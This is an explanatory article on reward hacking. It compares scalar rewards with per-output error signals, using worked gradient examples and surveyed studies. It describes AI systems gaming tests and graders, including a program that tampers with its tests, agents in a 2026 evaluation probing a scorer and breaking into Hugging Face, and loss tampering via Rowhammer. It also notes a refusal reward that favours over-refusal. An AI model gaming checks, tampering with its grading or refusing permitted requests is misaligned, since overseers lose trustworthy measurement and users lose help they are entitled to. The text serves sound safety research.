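# Reward hacking under scalar rewards and per-output error signals

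## The forms of training feedback and the meaning of reward hacking

Reward hacking is a failure in which training a machine-learning model improves the quantity it optimises but not the result the designers wanted. Most known cases come from reinforcement learning, where a model attempts a task and receives a single number for the attempt. Other training methods supply a correct answer to compare with, a choice between two attempts, or a score for each step. Researchers disagree about how much the form of feedback accounts for the failure.

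### How training changes a model

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position, it gives every possible next token a probability, and the probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The model is called a policy when viewed as a rule that gives each possible output a probability. When asked for a sorting program, one policy might write a working program in 60 out of 100 attempts and another in 95.

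A loss is a number that measures how far a prediction falls short, so lower is better. For text, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. A probability of 0.25 gives a loss of about 1.39, and a probability of 0.5 gives about 0.69. Training lowers the loss by gradient steps. Each step computes whether a small increase in each adjustable number inside the model would raise or lower the loss, then moves that number slightly in the direction that lowers it. For example, if a model has one such number, w, and its loss is (w − 3)², then at w = 5 the loss is 4 and its slope is 4. Subtracting 0.1 times the slope from w gives 4.6 and lowers the loss to 2.56.

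In supervised learning, developers supply a label, the target output for a given input. For example, the label might be a sorting program written by an engineer, and the loss compares the model's probabilities with that program token by token. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own program, a test runner scores it, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely.

Many tasks have no automated test. For example, only a reader can judge whether a summary is helpful. People cannot read millions of summaries, so developers train a reward model, a second network that predicts the score a person would give. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the method's core objective as optimising a proxy for human preferences while penalising distance from the starting model. A proxy is a quantity that training measures and optimises in place of the intended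 one.

The usual measure of that distance is the KL divergence, which for two probability distributions P and Q is the sum of P(x) · log(P(x)/Q(x)) over all outcomes x. Suppose the starting model opens a program with one of two words, each with probability 0.5, and the trained model uses them with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence of the trained model from the starting model is about 0.37. It would be zero if the probabilities had not changed. Swapping P and Q gives about 0.51, so the order matters.

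Training data can also be either fixed, such as programs that engineers wrote last year, or on-policy, meaning that the current model generated it. A model that learns only from fixed text never practises recovering from its own mistakes. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) calls this weakness exposure bias and identifies it as a drawback of training a student model on sequences that a teacher model wrote.

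### Five kinds of feedback on one program

Suppose a model is asked to write a function that returns the median of a list of numbers. Its attempt sorts the list and returns the middle element. This works for lists of odd length but fails for lists of even length, where the median is the average of the two middle elements. A developer could respond in at least five ways.

- A label is a correct reference program. It contains the missing case, and the loss shows at each token which way the model's probabilities should move.
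- A pass or fail comes from running the tests. One test uses a list of four numbers, so the attempt scores 0. Nothing in the 0 points to the faulty line, or even shows that the sorting was right. A score of this kind, for the final result alone, is an outcome reward.
- A preference comparison sets the attempt beside another program that handles even lists, and a judge picks the better one. The result is an order between the two programs, without a size and without a location.
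- A process reward scores each step. Sorting the list earns a 1 and returning the middle element earns a 0, which locates the fault and leaves the repair open.
- A teacher's token probabilities come from a stronger model that reads the attempt and computes how likely it would have been to write each token. The probability drops where the program returns an element without checking the length of the list. Training a student to match such probabilities on text the student wrote is on-policy distillation.

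The pass-or-fail result is a scalar reward, a single number that rates an attempt without showing what would have been better. The label and the teacher's probabilities are per-output error signals, since each provides a target to compare with the output, and the comparison gives the direction in which to change it. Much of current practice uses preference comparisons or process rewards, which fit neither description well.

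### Specification gaming and reward hacking

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines specification gaming as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In one example, the designers wanted a robot arm to put a red block on top of a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm earned the reward by turning the red block upside down. Krakovna and colleagues attribute the fault to the specification, because the learning algorithm worked as it should.

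Reward hacking is specification gaming that training produces. Training raises the measured reward, or lowers the measured loss, while the intended result fails to improve or gets worse. On the median task, a test suite with only odd-length lists would give the faulty program full reward. A program can also pass without solving the problem at all, and *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes coding environments deliberately left vulnerable to this. The definition includes loss because supervised training can also reinforce errors. If the reference programs mishandle even-length lists, supervised training will lower the loss by teaching the model to make the same mistake.

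OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known example, an agent trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game awards points for hitting targets along the course, and the researchers assumed that the score would reflect finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. Its score averaged 20% above that of human players, although it never completed the course.

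In July 2026, for example, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during an evaluation of their hacking ability. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 agents took part, and that they seemed to be trying more to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked than to steal its answers. Many could already produce the expected answer by illegitimate means but believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained it. OpenAI had apparently never implemented such a check.

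An evaluation does not update the model, so the attack is specification gaming. Whether reward hacking led to it depends on what happened earlier, in training. METR's investigation did not cover that question, but OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* does. It describes a training task in which an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent exploited a flaw in the setup to copy the original into its submission, and the positive reward it received reinforced the behaviour, which makes this reward hacking in the full sense. The link between this behaviour and the attack is less certain. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says only that such reinforcement may have contributed. It also stresses a different motive from the one METR emphasises, naming the search for solutions online as a primary driver.

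### When a proxy is safe to optimise

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. It rests on a policy's return, J, which is the total reward the policy collects on average (later rewards may count for less). Let J₁ be the return under the proxy and J₂ the return under the true reward. The pair is hackable, relative to a given set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

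J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

In words, some change of policy raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. If no such change exists, the pair is unhackable.

In their example, a robot cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the owner values each clean room at 1. If the proxy rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic alone earns 1 under the proxy and cleaning the other two rooms earns 0, although the true values are 1 and 2. This pair of proxy and true reward is hackable. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom, it still leaves out the kitchen, but no choice of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy and lower on the true reward. This pair is unhackable, so an incomplete proxy can be safe.

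The proxy is safe only if the robot chooses deterministically. If it can choose at random, there is a counterexample. A robot that always cleans only the attic has a proxy return and a true return of 1. A robot that always cleans the kitchen, and cleans the attic 90% of the time, has a proxy return of 0.9 and a true return of 1.9. Switching from the second robot to the first raises the proxy return but nearly halves the true return.

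Skalse and colleagues prove that this holds in general. When all policies are allowed, including random ones, a pair of reward functions is unhackable only if both rank every policy in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same return. The proof is short if a policy can pick another policy at random at the start and follow it throughout. In an unhackable pair where neither reward is constant, some policy is best under both rewards and some policy is worst under both. If a mixture follows the best policy with probability λ and the worst otherwise, both returns rise steadily as λ goes from 0 to 1. Any third policy must then match one mixture in proxy return and one in true return. If those two mixtures differ, the mixture halfway between them has a higher return than the third policy under one reward and a lower return under the other, which makes the pair hackable. The two mixtures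 must therefore be the same for every policy, so both rewards rank all policies in the same order.

The theorem covers any set of policies with some volume in it, so it still applies when we consider only policies that already do well on the proxy, or only nearly deterministic ones. For a finite set of policies, a useful unhackable proxy always exists, provided that the policies' visit counts (how often each takes each action in each situation) do not all lie on a single line. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that the original statement omitted this small condition. Language models sample their outputs at random, so the theorem fits them better than the finite-set result does, although it assumes a finite environment and a network of fixed design may not reach every policy it covers.

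How much hackability matters in practice is debatable. A pair of reward functions can be hackable even though training may never reach the policies that make it so. The definition also counts harmless cases. An agent learning to wash dishes could in principle solve climate change while scoring low on dishwashing, and that possibility alone makes the pair hackable. Skalse and colleagues concede that their condition is "arguably too strict" and that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking".

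Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define reward hacking in a way that is closer to how developers choose proxies. Their definition starts from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving or a language model before reinforcement learning. A reward counts as a proxy if it correlates with the true reward on the base policy's behaviour, and hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward below the base policy's level. In their traffic simulation, average speed correlates with short commutes while cars behave normally, but the correlation breaks down once training pushes speed up. This definition excludes absurd proxies and sets a threshold for failure. But it does not count a model as hacking if the model exploits its proxy and ends slightly above the base policy, however far it falls short of what its designers wanted.

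Both definitions take a reward function as given. Skalse and colleagues suggest limiting the set of policies, limiting the amount of optimisation, or abandoning reward optimisation for an alternative such as imitation learning. OpenAI's post on the boat race had already proposed learning from demonstrations, because most people would try to finish the course. Learning from demonstrations, in its simplest form, replaces a score with a label.

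### What "scalar against per-output" runs together

Replacing a score with a label changes at least four properties of the feedback, not only its level of detail, and these properties can vary separately.

Forms of training feedback differ most visibly in how much information they carry. A pass or fail result carries at most one bit for a whole program, while a label gives a target for every token. Dense feedback is not necessarily useful, however. *Dense Supervision but Sparse Guidance* examined a form of on-policy distillation on coding tasks, in which the teacher is the student model with access to extra feedback. In 45% to 71% of cases, the token on which the two disagreed most was in text unrelated to the program's logic, such as comments.

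The source of the outputs is separate from how detailed the feedback is. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* describes supervised fine-tuning as dense feedback on outputs from elsewhere, reinforcement learning as sparse feedback on the model's own outputs, and on-policy distillation as dense feedback on the model's own outputs. Feedback can therefore be detailed without being fixed.

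A target is independent if nothing the model writes can change the standard it has to meet. A stored reference program meets this condition because it stays the same whatever the model does. A test runner executes the model's own code, and a human judge reads the model's own argument, so the model's output could change the standard in either case. Krakovna and colleagues point out that designers commonly assume the agent can't affect the task specification, which can be false outside a sealed simulation.

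Forms of training feedback also differ in which consequences they credit to each choice. With an outcome reward, every token gets some of the credit for whatever happened up to the end of the test run, including unintended side effects. An ordinary label loss credits each token only for how well it matches the target at that position.

| Feedback on the program | Information | Usual author of the outputs | Can the output affect the grading? | Consequences credited |
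|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | A target for each token | A person or another model | No, once the label is stored | The token itself |
| Pass or fail | One bit per program | The model in training | Yes, if the program can reach the test runner | Everything up to the end of the test run |
| Choice between two programs | One bit per pair | The model or an earlier version | Yes, through what persuades the judge | Whatever the judge considers |
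| Score per step | One number per step | The model in training | Yes, through what persuades the scorer | The step alone, or later steps too |
| Teacher's token probabilities | A probability for each token | The model in training | Partly, since the teacher reads the student's text | Usually the next token |

Supervised learning on labels (the first row) and reinforcement learning on test results (the second row) differ in every column. If an experiment compares the two and the model trained on labels cheats less, the comparison alone cannot show which difference was responsible.

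## How a score and an error signal change a model

Training on a label and training on a score both update the model with a gradient step. A short calculation shows how the two steps differ for a model with the same parameters, apart from any differences in the data.

### The two updates

Before a model gives out probabilities, it computes a raw number, called a logit, for every possible output. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities:

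p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Raising one output's logit raises that output's probability and lowers the probability of every other output. A language model applies the softmax to tokens, but treating each output as a whole program makes the algebra shorter. Formulas of the same kind hold at each token.

Both updates depend on one property of the softmax. The derivative of output a's log-probability with respect to output i's logit is 1 − p_i if i and a are the same output, and −p_i otherwise.

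With a label, the loss is −log p_y, where y is the labelled output. A downhill step then changes each logit in proportion to

t_i − p_i

where t_i is 1 for the labelled output and 0 for every other. The change is target minus probability. It points towards the label wherever the model starts, and it shrinks to zero as the label's probability approaches 1.

A score comes without a target. Training instead tries to raise the average reward, J = Σ_j p_j r_j, where r_j is the reward that output j earns on average. Differentiating with the same property gives

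∂J/∂z_i = p_i r_i − p_i Σ_j p_j r_j = p_i (r_i − r̄)

where r̄ is the model's mean reward. An output gains if it scores above the model's own average and loses if it scores below. The size of the change also depends on how likely the output already is.

No training run can add up the rewards of every possible program, so it samples a few. This works because the slope of J is the average, over the model's own outputs, of the reward times the gradient of the output's log-probability. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) traces current methods back to this identity. The gradient of the log-probability is the label update with the model's own output as the label. Once the average reward r̄ is subtracted, the score determines how strongly the step makes that output more likely, or less likely if the score is below r̄. Subtracting r̄ makes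 single steps less noisy. It does not change the expected step, because the label updates average to zero over the model's own outputs.

### A correct program, an honest failure and an exploit

Suppose a model responds to the median task in one of three ways. It writes a correct program with probability 0.30 and an honest but faulty one with probability 0.69. With probability 0.01, it writes a program that tampers with the tests so that they always pass. The correct program earns 0.8 on average, because the tests time out on one run in five. The faulty program earns 0, and the tampering program earns 1.0. The mean reward is 0.30 × 0.8 + 0.01 × 1.0 = 0.25.

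| Program | Probability | Expected reward | Update from the score | Update from the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct program | 0.30 | 0.8 | +0.165 | +0.70 |
| Honest failure | 0.69 | 0 | −0.1725 | −0.69 |
| Test-tampering exploit | 0.01 | 1.0 | +0.0075 | −0.01 |

The label here is the correct program. Both the score and the error signal favour the correct program over the honest failure, but the score also raises the exploit's logit, while the error signal lowers it.

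The exploit has the highest reward of the three, but at first its low probability makes its update 22 times smaller than that of the correct program. Early in training, a developer would therefore see test results and real quality improve together.

As the failures disappear, the score that had made the correct program more likely starts to make it less likely. The correct program's update turns negative once the mean reward exceeds 0.8, which happens when the exploit becomes more than four times as likely as the honest failure. The exploit's update stays positive as long as any other program keeps some probability, because that keeps the mean reward below 1.0. For example, if the failures have vanished and the model writes the correct program 98% of the time, the mean reward is 0.804, and the updates are −0.0039 for the correct program and +0.0039 for the exploit.

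If the tests were not flaky, the correct program would always pass and earn the same reward as the exploit. The correct program's logit would then rise 30 times as fast as the exploit's, because the correct program is 30 times as likely. Both updates would fade as the failures disappeared, and the exploit would remain rare even though the score would not penalize it.

The label is safe here because somebody chose the right one. If the reference programs had included the exploit, its update would be +0.99, which is 132 times the update it gets from the score. The score would also suppress the exploit if the grader recognised it and awarded 0, since the mean would then be 0.24 and the exploit's update −0.0024. For both labels and scores, the sign of the update depends on which outputs the feedback favours.

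### Why a rare exploit may never be learned

The figure of +0.0075 is an average over many samples, and individual training steps differ from it. A common method is to sample a group of attempts at the same task and subtract the group's mean reward from each attempt's reward. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which is widely used, does this and usually rescales the rewards too. If each attempt has a 1% chance of using the exploit, the chance that it appears at least once in a group of 16 is 1 − 0.99¹⁶, or about 15%.

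In the other 85% of groups, the exploit's logit does not move, because the exploit is absent and the deviations from the group's mean add up to zero. When the exploit does appear, the step is much larger than average. Suppose a group contains one exploit, five correct programs of which four pass, and ten failures. The mean reward is 5/16, so the exploit's logit rises by (1 − 5/16)/16, or about 0.043, which is nearly six times the expected change.

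Training on a score can therefore reinforce only what the model tries. A grader may have a serious flaw that never affects training because no attempt exploits it. But the longer the run, the more likely the exploit is to appear. If it has a 15% chance of appearing in one group, it has an 80% chance of appearing at least once in ten.

Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) describes training a model on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each, or about 320,000 attempts. It estimates that the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, used 5.3 million. An exploit that the starting model would write once in a million attempts would have about a 27% chance of appearing in the smaller run and a 99.5% chance in the larger one, if every problem allowed it and training did not change its rate.

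The softmax example gives each program its own logit. A real network uses the same parameters for all its outputs, so an update that favours one program also affects similar ones. A model rewarded for a mild shortcut may become more likely to produce a more extreme one that it has never sampled, so the example probably understates how exploits spread.

### How many bits a score carries

Thinking Machines tested LoRA, a technique that freezes a model and trains a small add-on instead. In reinforcement learning on mathematics, even the smallest possible add-on learned as well as the full model did. In supervised learning, small add-ons fell behind once the data exceeded their capacity. The company explained this surprising result by comparing the information in one bit per program with the information in a target for every token.

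The explanation starts from the update itself. A step on one attempt is the gradient of the attempt's log-probability multiplied by a single number, the advantage, which is the reward minus the average. The gradient depends only on the model and on what it wrote. Everything the step reveals about the reward function must therefore come through the advantage, so the information in the step cannot exceed the entropy of that number:

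I(G; R | history) ≤ H(Adv)

Here G is the update, R is the unknown reward function, I is the information each gives about the other, and H is entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a quantity is. If the advantage can take B distinct values, the limit on this information is about log B, regardless of the size of the model or the length of the attempt. The limit is one bit when the attempt is graded only as pass or fail.

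A test result carries at most one bit of information, and only when the model passes half the time. At the 25% pass rate of the three-program example, a result carries 0.81 bits. At a pass rate of 1% it carries 0.08, and if the model always fails, it learns nothing. *bits per sample*, an essay on Dwarkesh Patel's website, stresses that for most of training, reinforcement learning gets far less information from each sample than supervised learning does.

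By this count, the 320,000 attempts at math problems supplied at most 320,000 bits, while the smallest add-on had about 3 million parameters. Thinking Machines estimates that when attempts run to thousands of tokens, a model gets about a thousand times less information per token from reinforcement learning than from supervised learning.

The limit applies to policy-gradient methods. Other kinds of reinforcement learning could extract more information from an attempt, for instance by learning to predict how the environment will respond. In supervised learning, the usual figure of about one bit per token measures the information needed to memorise the text, so it overstates how much generally useful information the model learns.

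For reward hacking, the more important limit is that the bit can't distinguish exploits from correct solutions. In the example, a pass raises the probability that a program is an exploit from 1% to 4% (0.01 out of 0.25), but the update can't treat exploits and correct solutions differently.

### Whether less information means more hacking

Models hack scores partly because scores carry so little information. Training on a full reference program rules out the exploit, while rewarding a pass does not. But a signal that carries little information doesn't always lead to hacking, and models can still hack one that carries more.

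A grader that passes correct programs and fails all others supplies only one bit, but it leaves nothing to exploit. Skalse and colleagues' work implies that the risk of reward hacking depends on whether the proxy and the true reward rank the model's possible policies in the same order, not on how detailed the proxy is.

More information can also make hacking worse. The bound in the previous argument counts bits about R, the reward function in use, not about what the designers wanted. If R has a flaw, a richer signal about R helps the model find it sooner.

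Learning an exploit takes few bits. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) describes a common view that reinforcement learning imparts so little information that it can only bring out behaviour already present in the starting model. If that view is right, hacking is still a concern, because singling out an exploit that already has a probability of 1% takes only log₂(100), or about 6.6 bits. Singling out the correct program, at 30%, takes about 1.7 bits. Both are tiny compared with the hundreds of thousands of bits in a modest training run.

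The amount of information in the feedback mainly affects how quickly the model learns to produce outputs the grader scores highly. A fair test would keep the same flawed grader and make its feedback more detailed.

### Detailed corrections from a flawed judge

When the grader is itself a neural network, backpropagation, the standard way of computing gradients, can find how each part of an output would have to change for the score to rise. It does this by working backwards through the grader from the score. This turns a single number into a correction for every part of the output, even though nobody has supplied a correct answer.

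*A Dual Back-Propagation Scheme for Scalar Reward Learning* (Munro, 1987) describes a small system built on this principle. One network produced a response to an input, and a second network received the input and the response and learned to predict the reward. Munro trained the predictor on random responses, froze it, and used its gradients to give each output of the first network its own correction. The actual reward depended on how close the response came to a hidden target, but the first network was trained only to increase the predicted reward.

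The first task was to compute the logical AND and OR of two inputs. After 20,000 presentations, the predicted reward for the two mixed inputs (one true and one false) was 0.83, while the actual reward was 0.26. By 100,000 presentations, the actual reward had risen to 0.51, but the network had found responses with a predicted reward of 0.85, above the environment's maximum of 0.8.

A harder task added a third input that reversed the required answers. Between 50,000 and 300,000 presentations, the average actual reward rose from 0.37 to 0.52. But for two of the eight input patterns, the predicted reward rose from 0.78 to 0.82 while the actual reward fell from 0.50 to about 0.44. This is overoptimisation, the stage of training when the proxy still rises while the intended quality falls. It occurred even though each output received its own correction, because the corrections came from the predictor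 and inherited its errors.

Both signals have also been used on a much larger problem, image generation. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes some of it at each of perhaps 50 steps, until an image remains. A separate network then scores the image, for example on its beauty. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) introduced DDPO, which treats the steps as a sequence of decisions and the score as an ordinary scalar reward. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) introduced DRaFT, which instead sends the gradient of the score back through the image and the denoising steps. *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation* (2023) introduced a similar method, AlignProp.

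The gradient methods raise the score much faster. Clark and colleagues report that DRaFT maximised an aesthetic score more than 200 times as fast as DDPO. In AlignProp's tests, the starting model averaged 5.73 on a ten-point aesthetic scale for the training prompts. DDPO raised this to 7.18 and AlignProp to 8.94. With a scorer trained on human preferences, AlignProp took 48 minutes to reach the same score that DDPO reached in about 23 hours.

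More detailed feedback did not necessarily lead to more hacking. People compared images from models trained with the two methods on the same preference scorer. They judged AlignProp's images to be of better quality in 82.4% of cases and more faithful to the prompt in 63.6%. At that stage of training, the model with the higher score also produced better images. The comparison does not show which method loses more quality for each point of reward, because the two models had reached different scores.

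During AlignProp's development, sending the gradient back through all the denoising steps made the model produce the same image for every prompt within two passes through the training data. Randomly varying the number of steps the gradient passed through solved the problem. Clark and colleagues' models improved at first, then settled on nearly identical high-scoring images. Randomly disabling 95% of the scorer's units during training did not prevent this. When they rewarded images for being hard to compress, the model covered them in fine texture and drew an octopus with more than eight arms.

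The same method can be used to attack a judge on purpose. Clark and colleagues trained a generator to respond to prompts such as "mouse" with images that a standard classifier would label as something else, like a cat. In the three-program example, the exploit had to appear in a sample before training could reinforce it. A gradient through the scorer points towards a weakness near the current output even if the model has never produced an image that exploits it. Detailed feedback from a flawed judge can therefore be more dangerous than a bare score from it.

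These failures also occur in scalar training. *Avoiding mode collapse in diffusion models fine-tuned with reinforcement learning* (2024) addresses the loss of variety in models trained with DDPO. The survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) describes how scores keep rising late in scalar-reward training while images develop artefacts and oversaturated colours.

Clark and colleagues blame collapse on flaws in the reward. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) argues instead that collapse follows from maximising expected reward itself. The softmax algebra supports the second view for loss of variety. The average Σ p_i r_i is highest when all the probability sits on the top-scoring output, so even with a perfect scorer of single images, a model would earn the most reward by always drawing the best one. A penalty for moving away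 from the starting model changes that optimum. Lost quality is a separate failure, though, and the octopus's extra arms do come from a faulty reward.

Recent measurements suggest that a method's details matter as much as its family. *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* (2025) asked annotators to compare three images and mark the least detailed or most overprocessed one as hacking. Among gradient methods, leaving out the early denoising steps, which settle the overall content, made oversaturation and artefacts more likely. Because annotators had to pick one of the three images, the results rank the variants but do not give an absolute rate of hacking.

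*Explore or Converge?* (2026) gives similar evidence that the same proxy score can accompany very different amounts of damage. In its examples of images with similar reward scores, those from its own method stay varied and true to the prompt, while those from an earlier method, TDPO, lose both variety and meaning.

Some remedies also apply to both families. *Generator-Aligned Reward Modeling with Target-Aware Bounded Optimization for Visual Generation* (2026) derives a target for the reward from real examples and caps the reward smoothly. It uses the capped reward in both direct gradient training and a version of GRPO, which makes sense if the problem is optimising an imperfect score without limit. Clark and colleagues tested a remedy applied after training. They trained on one preference scorer and checked the results on another. Scaling back the trained add-on, which moves the model part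 of the way towards its starting point, preserved the second score better than stopping early or penalising KL divergence.

### More for the grader to check, one number for the model

The image-generator experiments tested more detailed feedback from a flawed judge. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead kept the score as a single number and changed what the grader examined. It studied models that answer questions about images, using four sizes of the Qwen3-VL model, from 2 billion to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Each model first learned from example answers, which gave a baseline, and then trained on automated rewards.

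To detect hacking, the researchers needed a standard separate from the training reward. They used a much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, which they call an oracle. They gave it the image, the question, a risk label and a reference answer, and it classified each response as hacking or not. It also scored the responses before and after reinforcement learning on a scale from 0 to 10. The oracle is a model rather than a panel of people. Its instructions also count generic or irrelevant answers as hacking, so it may classify some ordinary failures as hacking.

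The contrast is clearest on questions about charts. When the reward depended only on the format of the answer, the reward grew 4.7 times while accuracy grew 1.1 times. Accuracy improved by 0.172 per unit of extra reward, compared with 0.724 to 0.769 for rewards that checked the answer. The gain per unit is the better guide because the multiples depend on where each quantity started. Accuracy did not fall under the format-only reward, but the oracle's scores did.

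The other task, on safety, required the model to answer harmless requests and refuse risky ones. The simplest reward, which Yao and colleagues call outcome-only, depended on the request's risk label and whether the response contained a refusal. It was +3 for refusing a risky request and −3 for answering one, and +1.5 for answering a harmless request and −1.5 for refusing one.

With these numbers, the right behaviour earns more in each case, but a model that is unsure of the risk does better by refusing whenever it puts the chance of risk above one third. The training set contained 415 harmless requests and 234 risky ones (36%). Ignoring small adjustments for length and repetition, a model that could not tell the two apart would average about +0.12 if it refused everything and −0.12 if it answered everything.

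The smallest model's results fit this account. Under the outcome-only reward, the oracle classified 42.6% of its responses as hacking. The rate fell to 25.5% under a second reward that also compared the response's words with a reference answer. For the largest model, the rate fell from 18.3% to 11.9%. Larger size alone did not fix the problems with the outcome-only reward, since 54.9% of the largest model's responses under that reward were worse than the baseline's.

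Both rewards give the model one number per response. The answer-aware reward helps because its number depends on something closer to the intended result. Since the reward is still a scalar, the improvement is evidence that the scalar form is not the only cause of hacking.

Yao and colleagues also checked whether training created the failures or merely left them in place. They looked only at responses that received a higher training reward than the baseline's response to the same request. In several settings, hacking was more common among these higher-scoring responses than among all responses, which is what the positive update on the exploit would produce in the three-program example.

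The rule that converts the score into an update also affects how often a model hacks the reward. One stress test used an extreme reward that gave +5 for one exact refusal sentence, +1 for other responses containing "sorry" or "cannot", and −1 for nearly everything else, with deductions for length. The +1 reward made the exact sentence easier to find, since a model could first learn to apologise and then reach the right wording by chance. With GRPO, the hacking rate was between 48% and 53%, depending on the size of the model. With RLOO, which compares each attempt with the average of the others in its group, it was 67% to 68%. Yao and colleagues suggest that GRPO's rescaling dilutes extreme rewards, so the model discovers the shortcut more slowly. With a third method, DAPO, the rate fell from 67.2% in the smallest model to 45.5% in one four times as large.

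The last comparison is the most relevant to whether extra information helps. Yao and colleagues added a check on visual evidence to the answer-aware safety reward. Using a list of the visible objects and features in each image, the new reward gave a bonus for mentioning them and penalised words found in neither the list nor the reference answer. The hacking rate rose at all four sizes, by between 2.2 and 3.4 percentage points. A response could get the bonus by naming objects without using them to answer the question.

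For the smallest model, the increase from 25.5% to 27.7% is about seven responses in a test set of 320, which could easily be chance. The finding is more credible because the change goes in the same direction at four model sizes, though the effect is small.

On the chart questions, Yao and colleagues replaced the word lists with a large model that judged whether the answer was grounded in the image. This visual check lowered the hacking rate from 10.0% to 8.5%. They conclude that whether extra information helps depends on how reliable the verifier is. That is plausible, but the comparison changes the task as well as the verifier. The judge in training was Qwen3-VL-235B, which also served as the oracle, so part of the improvement may come from using the same model in both roles.

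## Whether a model can influence its own grading

In the three-program example, the exploit earned full reward because the program could access the tests that graded it. A model can't influence a stored reference program this way. Such labels are independent of the model, which is the basis of a well-known argument that supervised learning is safe from reward hacking. The argument is mainly about reward tampering, which means interfering with the process that computes the grade.

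### The argument from independent labels

In AI safety, an oracle is a system that only answers questions. *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (Dai, 2019) discusses one design. After the oracle answers, a random draw decides whether people may read the answer or the episode will be used for training. In a training episode, the answer stays hidden, and what actually happens becomes the label.

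Dai argued that reward hacking can't happen in this kind of training, on three premises:

- The label comes about without any influence from the oracle's answer.
- During a training episode, only an automated system reads the answer.
- That system just measures the distance between the answer and the label, a calculation too simple to subvert.

If all three conditions hold, the oracle can lower its loss only by answering closer to the label. This benefit extends to ordinary use because training episodes are drawn at random, and an oracle that can't predict which episodes will count as training can't behave well only in those.

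Training on a stored reference program meets the same premises, although it involves no random draw. Grading by a test runner or a human judge does not meet them.

The premises don't guarantee that the label is right, and Dai's post lists other remaining dangers. For example, an oracle might give answers that suit a hostile group because it predicts that the group will seize control of its training signal.

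### The intended loss and the reported loss

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, objected in the comments that a physical system calculates the loss, and that the oracle's predictions can affect physical systems. The computer that calculates the distance between two numbers can be hacked, even though the distance itself can't. Making that computer harder to attack would restrict the oracle but not stop it from searching for a way around the restrictions. Paul Christiano, another researcher in the field, replied that gradient descent would not optimise for such an attack.

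*Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* (Byrnes, 2021) distinguishes the loss that the developers intended, f(θ), from the loss that the hardware outputs, F(θ), where θ stands for the model's parameters. The two are normally equal, but they differ if running the model with certain parameters corrupts the computer's memory. This can happen through Rowhammer, a known attack in which a program accesses some memory cells so often that neighbouring cells change their values. Backpropagation differentiates the intended calculation, so it follows the gradient of f. It can't follow the gradient of F because the corruption is not a step in that calculation.

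The earlier model has one adjustable number w and an intended loss of (w − 3)². Suppose that any w above 6 corrupts the memory, so that the computer reports a loss of 0. At w = 6.5, the intended loss is 12.25 but the reported loss is 0. Backpropagation still computes a slope of 7, and a step of 0.1 times the slope moves w to 5.8, where the tampering stops.

Trial and error gives the opposite result. A search that tries several values and keeps whichever has the lowest reported loss will choose 6.5 over 3.5, which has an honest loss of 0.25. Numerical differentiation, which nudges w and compares the reported losses, is also vulnerable. Between 5.99 and 6.01 the reported loss drops from 8.94 to 0, so the estimated slope points into the tampering region. Byrnes concludes that a model trained by backpropagation is as likely to lose a tampering trick as to keep it, while trial and error would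 keep the trick and refine it.

A model trained with policy gradients can influence its own grading because the reported reward multiplies each update. If a program the model writes makes the test runner report a pass, that pass goes into the update. Training on labels also uses backpropagation, but its updates don't use the reported loss.

The protection has limits even in supervised learning. A developer who trains ten models and keeps the one with the lowest reported loss is running trial and error on F, regardless of what happened within each run. Tampering could also corrupt the gradient calculation, though Byrnes expects the damage to be haphazard because nothing would steer it towards more reliable tampering. The argument also assumes that f is worth following. When f includes a learned judge, as in the image-generation experiments, the judge's weaknesses are part of f, and backpropagation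 finds them efficiently.

### Models that pursue low loss as a goal

Christiano's reply covered what gradient descent optimises for, but not what the resulting model might do. Training could produce a mesa-optimiser, a model that searches for outputs that serve some goal. That goal may not match the training loss, and the problem of making them match is called inner alignment.

Dai illustrated the difficulty with two possible models. The first tries to minimise the actual distance between its answer and the label, and the second tries to minimise the number that the grading computer reports. They give identical answers in every training episode without tampering, so their losses are the same in those episodes. The second model would tamper with the computer if it had the opportunity. Even the first might try to change the label, since that would also reduce the distance. Developers would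 need a model that minimises the distance while acting as if it had no influence on the label, which Dai called "a rather unnatural kind of agent".

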